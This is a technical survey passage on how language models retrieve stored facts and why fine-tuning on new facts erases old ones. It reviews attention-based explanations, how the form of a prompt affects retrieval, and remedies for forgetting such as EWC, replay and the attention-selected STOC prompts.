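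A model can fail to retrieve a stored fact because it gives too little attention to the subject. Suppose $p$ favours "actor" over the right answer by 2 points, and the subject supports only the right answer. To answer correctly, the model must give the subject more than one sixth of its attention if the salience is 10, and more than two thirds if the salience is 1.

To see how fine-tuning changes attention, let $x_o$ have a one for the correct object and zeros elsewhere, and let $\hat p$ be the predicted probabilities. The attention update is then proportional to

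$$(x_o - \hat p)^\top W_V e_s - (x_o - \hat p)^\top W_V e_p .$$

Each term measures how much a token's stored scores would help correct the prediction. The subject gains attention if its scores help more than the relation's, and loses attention if they help less. Since $p$ occurs in every question about the relation, one update changes attention for all subjects. Many little-known facts can therefore make the model attend too little to every name, while well-known facts tend to increase that attention.

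In synthetic experiments, fine-tuning on the most frequent facts gave about 10% better accuracy than fine-tuning on the least frequent ones. The model could recall all these facts in their pre-training format, so missing knowledge can't explain the gap. The gap shrank with longer pre-training, as expected if even rare facts eventually become salient.

Ghosal and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on PopQA questions about countries, sports and occupations. They used only questions whose answers were "USA", "soccer" and "actor", and split them by the subject's popularity. Both halves had the same answers, so a model could learn either half perfectly by always giving the same answer for each relation. On questions with other answers, accuracy was 44.5% after fine-tuning on popular subjects, 37.4% after fine-tuning on unpopular ones and 20.1% without fine-tuning.

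The gap was largest for unpopular test subjects and almost absent for the most popular fifth, which fits the idea that weak facts need more attention. Llama-7B also attended more to the subject's name after fine-tuning on popular subjects. These results are good support for the theory, although nobody changed the attention directly to see whether the answers would change too.

It is also unclear whether Llama knew the unpopular facts at all. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists several controlled studies in which fine-tuning on unknown facts increased hallucination. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the increase to the loss of old facts, which would be a different cause from low attention to names.

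### Where the two explanations differ

Both theories predict that well-known facts make better fine-tuning data, but they explain retrieval failures differently. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the failures to attention. Xu and Chen attribute them to templates that fine-tuning hasn't connected with the question format, and in their account attention to the subject stays roughly equal to attention to the format token.

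The two theories also predict different wrong answers. In Xu and Chen's proofs, an uncovered template outranks the object, so the model would answer "was born in" instead of "Paris". They offer this as a simplified mechanism for hallucination, but it looks more like a failure to follow the question format. In Ghosal and colleagues' theory, the model gives a plausible but wrong object, which is closer to what people usually call hallucination. This error resembles the guessing from the relation alone that Nichani and colleagues found during training, except that here the model already knows the fact.

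The theories differ more clearly on the effect of adding little-known facts to good fine-tuning data. Under the covering condition, extra facts can only help, as long as training stops in time, but Ghosal and colleagues argue that they can do harm. On history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, Llama-7B scored 61.4% after fine-tuning on the more familiar half of the questions, 58.8% after fine-tuning on all of them, and 55.6% after fine-tuning on the less familiar half. On the other data sets, fine-tuning on a subset of popular facts worked about as well as fine-tuning on the full set, or better. These results favour the attention theory, at least when the fine-tuning data already covers most wordings.

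Both theories could be partly right. One could test them directly by pre-training a model on some facts in one wording repeated 50 times, and on others in five wordings repeated ten times each. If only frequency matters, both groups should be equally useful for fine-tuning, but if coverage matters, the second should be more useful.

### Learning a form of question before the fact

A model usually learns a fact and a way of expressing it at the same time. When it then fails to answer a question, it is hard to tell whether the fact is weakly stored or the form of the question is unfamiliar. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) separated these two causes by training models in two stages. First, one copy of Pythia-410M learned 1,000 invented capitals as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy learned the same capitals in five forms,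 including questions and instructions. Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

| Prompt for a new capital | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

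Both copies had seen only the first of these prompts in training. They had learned the new capitals equally well, so the difference must come from what they had already learned about forms of questions. Training the first copy four times as long on the new capitals didn't help it with the list form ("- Capital of X:"). The last two rows show that the advantage has limits.

The skill transferred across relations, as accuracy on the list form was still 90% when the first stage used currencies instead of capitals. Larger models from the Pythia, Qwen and Llama families gave similar results, although Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 60% on the list form even when the first stage contained only statements.

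The model began to learn the skill from a few examples. Jang and colleagues skipped the five-form first stage and instead wrote some of the new facts in the five forms. When they did this for 1% of the facts, accuracy on the list form for the other facts was 12%. It rose to 38% at 5% and 74% at 20%. The covering condition alone would not predict this gradual rise, because these facts have only one template, which a single example would cover. However, the model also had to generalise from the five forms to the list form.

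The last few words of a prompt mattered most. Changing "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised the first copy's accuracy from zero to 95%, while adding 30 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt made little difference. Jang and colleagues therefore examined the vector at the last position, just before the answer. When they replaced this vector in layer 4 with the vector from the matching statement, the model answered the list form correctly 96% of the time. The reverse replacement reduced accuracy on statements from 99.7% to 2.3%. Replacing the vector at the country's name had no effect.

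The replacement vector didn't have to come from the same fact. Vectors from a question about another country and from a question about a currency each gave 95%. The vector therefore can't have supplied the answer, and must have changed how the model retrieves a fact it already stores. This agrees with the experiments of Geva and colleagues, in which attention at the last position extracts the answer from the subject's vector.

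Part of the effect comes from changing the last word. At the input, replacing the last vector is the same as replacing the colon with "is". Even in layer 4, the vector from "The weather today is" restored 73% of the answers. By layer 6, the vector from that sentence restored only 2%, while vectors from questions about a country still restored 70% to 78%. The layer 6 vectors from those questions therefore contain more than the identity of the last word.

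Jang and colleagues also changed this vector during training. They trained a model only on statements while shifting the last vector before the answer towards the vectors that other forms produce, and applied no shift during testing. Accuracy on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to calculate the shift, rose from 2.4% to 94.3%. Random shifts of the same size gave 10%. This is strong evidence that a model's internal state when it learns a fact affects which prompts can later retrieve it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, random shifts raised accuracy from 48% to 72%, while the targeted shift raised it to 99%.

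These failures are milder than those Allen-Zhu and Li found. The capitals appeared in short sentences, with no earlier facts about the country that the model could have used to predict the answer. The model could therefore link each capital to its country, and a suitable prompt or a small change to one vector was enough to retrieve it.

### Querying a memory through examples

A prompt can also indicate a relation through examples instead of naming it. In "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", the relation is country of origin. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* studies how a model can learn to answer such prompts when it already stores the facts. In its setup, the feed-forward layer is a frozen memory, and fine-tuning changes only attention. The memory can complete a fact from any two of its parts, so it can return the relation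 for a subject and an object, as well as the object for a subject and a relation.

The model answers in two steps. It first outputs the relation, then uses it to look up the object. Suppose the prompt is "Anna, Paris, Ben, London, Carol", which lists birthplaces, and Anna and Ben again work in each other's city of birth. Let $v_1, \dots, v_4$ be the attention weights of the first four words. The memory's units square their inputs, so the two relations get the scores

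$$\text{born in: } (v_1+v_2)^2 + (v_3+v_4)^2, \qquad \text{works in: } (v_1+v_4)^2 + (v_2+v_3)^2,$$

apart from terms that are the same for both. The difference is $2(v_1 - v_3)(v_2 - v_4)$.

With equal weights, the difference is zero, because the sum of the four embeddings doesn't show which city belongs to whom. Training first approaches equal weights, which explains why the model at that stage gets only about half of such confusing prompts right. A small random change then lets training move away from equal weights. The model learns to give equal attention to the two words within each pair, but more to one pair than to the other. With weights of 0.4 for Anna and Paris and 0.1 for Ben and London, the scores are 0.68 and 0.50, so the model correctly outputs "born in". It then attends to Carol and retrieves her birthplace.

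The number of training prompts needed for this task grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of subjects. In the experiments, eight prompts were often enough for high accuracy on the first step, and accuracy on the second step was always perfect. It is plausible that so few prompts are enough because training in the proof adjusts just 13 relevant numbers, which are attention scores between positions and apply to every subject and relation. Training the whole attention layer on top of a pre-trained feed-forward layer produced a similar pattern of attention to pairs.

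The model can learn this only if the training data names the relation as an intermediate step. Without that step, this partly frozen model's accuracy can't exceed one third. The theorem also assumes a memory that returns the right object for every subject and relation. Allen-Zhu and Li's single-biography model had no such memory.

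## Why learning new facts erases old ones

Facts change, so a model often has to learn new ones after pre-training. The obvious method is to train it on text that states the new facts, but this often damages its knowledge of facts it learned earlier. The three accounts of storage place this damage in different parts of the model, which affects how to prevent it.

### Confident errors and sudden collapse

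Zucchet and colleagues tested their eight-layer model on 16,000 invented people who were not in its training data. Ideally, the model would give each possible answer a probability that matches how common it is. But once the model began to recall facts about people in its training data, its loss on the unseen people rose above the loss these probabilities would give. It was assigning high probabilities to wrong birthplaces and employers, though its predictions were still less confident for unseen people than for those in the training data.

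Interference in an associative memory could produce such errors, because an unfamiliar name retrieves a mixture of the answers stored for other people. Once the stored scores are large enough to give confident, correct answers for familiar names, this mixture can also produce a wrong answer with high confidence.

The researchers then took a model that knew 64,000 people and trained it only on biographies of new people. Recall of the old facts collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people. The collapse was worse when there were more new people, although the model kept some accuracy. Mixing old biographies into the training data reduced the final damage but didn't prevent the initial drop.

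The confident errors help explain this timing. Cross-entropy produces large gradients when a model is confidently wrong, so the first steps make large changes to the weights, which also affect the model's recall of people with similar internal vectors. More training on people already in the training data caused no such collapse. In one run, it raised accuracy on 120,000 rarely mentioned people from about 50% to nearly 70%.

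### Where the damage occurs

Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns hardly changed when a model was fine-tuned on facts about new people. This is evidence against the idea that the model forgets because its attention shifts away from the right words. They also reproduced the main effects in a network without attention, which had one hidden layer of 256 units and learned to map 8,192 random vectors to 30 possible objects. When they trained it on new pairs, it quickly lost many old ones and learned the new ones more slowly.

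Interference between stored pairs is therefore enough to cause the collapse, but this doesn't prove that the transformer's damage was in its feed-forward layers. Stable attention patterns show only that the model still attends to the same words. The value and output matrices, which determine what attention copies from those words, may have changed.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that recall of old facts could also collapse in an eight-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. Most of the damage came from the value and output matrices, and little from the query and key matrices.

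In a pretrained model, the feed-forward layers seem to matter more. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* trained different parts of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known:

| Parts trained | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on old facts not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
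| Attention | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Training the feed-forward layers alone reproduced both the learning and the forgetting. When only the attention layers were trained, the model kept its old facts but learned almost no new ones, so this result doesn't show that storing new facts in attention would cause less forgetting.

### Facts that are hidden rather than lost

Some of the old facts may still be in the model. Zheng and colleagues introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for losses that brief training on a few old examples can undo. Palit and colleagues found that recall can return even without any old examples.

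Researchers divided each relation's possible objects into two halves. Facts about one group of 2,000 people used objects from the first half, and facts about another 2,000 used objects from the second. After the model had learned both groups, the researchers trained it on 500 new people whose objects all came from the second half. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on the new people alone, and then slowly declined. When the new people's objects came from both halves, recall declined only slowly.

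To explain this, they use a small associative memory in which all keys share a component $\mu$:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i .$$

The other component, $e_i$, is random and specific to each fact. While the network learns $n$ new facts, the hidden vector $h_a$ of an old fact changes at the rate

$$\dot h_a = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b \left(k_b^\top k_a\right)\delta_b \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

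where $\delta_b$ is the gradient of new fact $b$'s loss with respect to its own hidden vector, and $\bar\delta$ is the average of these gradients. Any two keys overlap by about $\alpha$, so all the old vectors shift in the same direction, towards the objects that are common in the new data. If Paris and Tokyo are in the other half, both lose to the new cities, but the vectors still distinguish people born in Paris from people born in Tokyo.

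Recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales every hidden vector to a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the part of the vector that identifies a particular fact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them, and training reverses it. Without normalisation, the small network never recovered.

In the transformer, subtracting the average change in the old facts' scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, removing the largest single component (the top singular direction) from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts. Removing a random component of the same size made no difference. Without this intervention, recall of the old facts recovered only when the new facts were random facts about invented people, and kept falling when the new facts were about real products,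 whose names gave clues to their manufacturers.

These results suggest that "erased" is often too strong for early forgetting. But the common shift may not fully explain the collapse that Zucchet and colleagues observed. In their experiment, the facts about new people apparently drew their objects from the same lists as the facts about old people. Palit and colleagues saw only a slow decline under that condition.

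### Penalties on changing the weights

Wang and colleagues argue that training only on new text moves the table of token scores towards that text's statistics. The old table is just a starting point, so they conclude that the old facts eventually disappear.

The paper's equations don't fully support this. If every name were a single token, training on the new text would leave the columns for the old names intact, because those names never occur in it. The invented people share parts of names, which makes forgetting more likely, but many different tables can still predict the new text equally well. The old table partly determines which one training reaches.

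A common remedy is to penalise changes to important weights:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{k}{2}\sum_i \omega_i\left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\right)^2 .$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the importance of weight $i$, and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues argue that such a penalty slows forgetting without changing where training ends. In general, this is wrong. If the new loss for one weight is roughly $\frac{h}{2}(\theta - \theta^{\text{new}})^2$, the combined loss has its minimum at

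$$\theta = \frac{h\,\theta^{\text{new}} + k\omega\,\theta^{\text{old}}}{h + k\omega}.$$

With $k\omega = h$, the weight stops halfway between its old and new values, however long training lasts.

The researchers acknowledge that $k$ trades off old knowledge against new. Their conclusion also assumes that some weights in every token's column have almost no importance, so the penalty leaves them free to move. They justify this by comparing the number of parameters with the number of facts. But if a weight really has no effect on the old facts, changing it won't erase them.

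A better argument is that the usual measure of importance can be misleading. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method they tested, uses the Fisher information, which for a table entry is proportional to $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to Paris as Anna's birthplace and 0.01% to London. London's entry has an importance of about 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for an object with a probability of 50%. EWC therefore barely penalizes raising London's score, although raising it by 9.2 would make London as likely as Paris.

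Wang and colleagues took the Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B models that had learned five biographies per person, with a first-token accuracy of about 95%, and trained them on 20,000 new people, with or without EWC:

| Penalty strength $k$ | Pythia: old facts, first token | Pythia: new facts, exact match | Qwen: old facts, first token | Qwen: new facts, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 68.5% | 25.2% | 65.2% |
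| $10^6$ | 9.0% | 39.5% | 23.2% | 39.7% |
| $10^7$ | 9.1% | 9.7% | 12.6% | 18.6% |
| $10^8$ | 8.7% | 11.8% | 13.2% | 10.0% |

EWC slowed forgetting early on, but it didn't preserve more old facts by the end, and it made the models worse at learning new facts in full. Training stopped once first-token accuracy on the new facts reached about 90%, so the table compares forgetting after similar progress on the new facts. It doesn't show where the combined loss would converge.

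*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* supports the practical conclusion. With EWC, a simpler penalty or other limits on the weights, Qwen2.5-1.5B retained 78% to 84% of the old facts, compared with 78% under ordinary fine-tuning. In a test with invented places, strengthening the simpler penalty reduced forgetting, but the model then learned fewer new facts, as one would expect if the penalty moves the minimum.

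Self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier snapshot, worked much better. The model retained 91% of the old facts and learned nearly as many new ones as with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Replay

Replay mixes old text, or text that the old model generates, into the new training data. If new text makes up a share $\alpha$ of the mixture, the loss becomes

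$$L(\theta) = \alpha L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{old}}(\theta).$$

Mixing old text into the training data also moves the minimum of the loss, but unlike a quadratic penalty, it still measures how well the model predicts old text even after the weights have changed a lot. A small share of old text can be enough because many old and new facts don't contradict each other. For a token that occurs only in old text, the share affects how fast its column is corrected, but not the column's final values.

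Wang and colleagues also argue that replay helps by causing larger random fluctuations around the minimum. This explanation is less convincing, because the fluctuations average out to zero and don't favour old facts.

When 20% of the training data consisted of real old biographies, one for each person, Qwen still recalled the first token of 94.9% of the old objects. With two biographies for half of the people and none for the rest, it recalled 82.8%. If it did as well on the included half as in the first condition, it must have recalled about 71% for the people left out. Without replaying old biographies, it recalled only 25.2%. Replaying some facts therefore seems to protect others too, perhaps by preventing the kind of common shift that Palit and colleagues describe.

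### Choosing prompts by attention

Developers often can't reuse the original training data, so the old model may have to generate the replay text. LAMOL, an earlier method, prompts it with special tokens. Wang and colleagues propose STOC (Selecting Tokens via attentiOn Contribution), which uses short pieces of the new text as prompts. It works as follows:

1. The model processes a new text, and STOC averages the attention to each token over all layers and heads.
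2. A sliding window selects fixed-length snippets that receive a lot of attention.
3. The old model continues these snippets, and the results become replay text, with an optional step to remove near-duplicates.

The idea comes from their theory that models attend more to tokens that narrow down the answer. Such tokens should also prompt the model to produce specific facts. With 80% new data, the models' first-token accuracy on old facts was as follows:

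| Replay text | Pythia-160M | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations of random snippets | 16.6% | – |
| LAMOL | 20.5% | 65.8% |
| STOC | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Real old biographies, one per person | – | 94.9% |

In Pythia, STOC preserved far more old facts than the other methods, with about the same accuracy on new ones. Freezing the first six layers raised its accuracy to 55.7%. Without freezing, however, its accuracy fell to 22.0% when the share of new data rose to 90%. In Qwen, STOC was only slightly better than LAMOL, and using real biographies worked much better than either.

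The comparison with random snippets shows that the choice of prompt matters, but it is weaker evidence for the theory behind STOC, because attention may simply pick out names, and selecting names directly might work just as well. The old model may also produce confident but false statements about the people in the prompts.

The gains were smaller on three sets of real facts. With each method at its best setting, STOC retained 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points more than LAMOL in five of six tests and about the same in the sixth. Some of the replay text was plainly invented, including a question about "Epabanda sharangas, the mountain goats of the Philippines".

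Wang and colleagues also trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on a billion tokens of legal text. Without replay, both scored below 25% on MMLU's non-legal questions, no better than guessing among four options. With STOC they scored 40% and 42%, while with LAMOL both scored 39%.

### Forgetting in the geometric account

Learning new facts should erase fewer old ones if a model stores facts in the embeddings of their subjects. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that a frozen feed-forward layer can often answer questions about new facts once the embeddings contain the new objects. If each name is a single token, a model could therefore learn about new people by changing only their embeddings and leaving other people's unchanged.

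Training could still damage parts that all subjects share, such as the selector and the objects' output vectors. Many old facts would then fail at once, and repairing the shared parts would restore them all at once. A damaged selector should also tend to return a different object belonging to the same person, as it does when a model has too few dimensions.

There seems to be no direct test of these predictions. One test could train a model on facts about new single-token subjects, then restore its old feed-forward and output weights while keeping the new embeddings. If the geometric account is right, the model should again recall most of the old facts and still recall many of the new ones.

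The existing evidence is indirect. Palit and colleagues restored many facts at once, as expected under the geometric account, but they explain this result with an associative memory. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Qwen learned 94% of the new facts when only its feed-forward layers could change. So, at least in fine-tuning, a model can learn new facts without storing them in its input embeddings.

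The same study compared invented places that had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", with places that had random identifiers. After the model learned 10,000 new facts, its accuracy on old facts fell by 10.3 percentage points with realistic names and 2.1 with identifiers. After a million, it fell by 39 points with realistic names and by no more than 4 with identifiers, so a lack of space can't be the main cause. This pattern is expected if facts are stored in associative memories, because similar keys interfere more. But it would also be expected if facts were stored in token embeddings, since "Bergadena" shares tokens with real names.

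### Overwriting during pre-training

Models also forget during pre-training, but frequent text keeps returning, which acts as natural replay. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied this process in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They looked at verbatim text rather than facts, and counted a passage as memorised if the model could continue its first 32 tokens with exactly the next 32.

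At each checkpoint, they simulated a training step and calculated how different parts of the update changed the loss on a passage. An update component $u$, which the optimiser subtracts from the weights, changes the loss by

$$-\Phi^\top u = -\|\Phi\|\,\|u\|\cos(\Phi,u),$$

where $\Phi$ is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged over the step. A positive cosine means that the update helps the model remember the passage, and a negative one means that it causes forgetting.

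In Pythia-1B, updates from other text increasingly weakened the model's memorisation of passages that occurred more than five times in the training data. Weight decay did the same, and the damage was concentrated in the lowest layers. Memorised passages that occurred at most five times were damaged much less. Eichin and colleagues conclude that frequent passages need repetition to repair constant damage, whereas rare ones stay memorised because other updates mostly do not affect them.

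Selection may explain part of this difference, because the researchers chose passages that the final model still remembered. If other text had overwritten a rare passage, the model would have had few chances to relearn it, so the passage probably wouldn't have been in the sample. The simulated steps also left out the optimiser's momentum, which the public checkpoints don't include.

Like the fine-tuning experiments, these results show that learning one text can damage what a model has stored from another. But reciting a passage requires its exact wording, and may depend on mechanisms that factual recall doesn't need. Intervening on a single attention head stopped models with up to a billion parameters from reciting the memorised passages.
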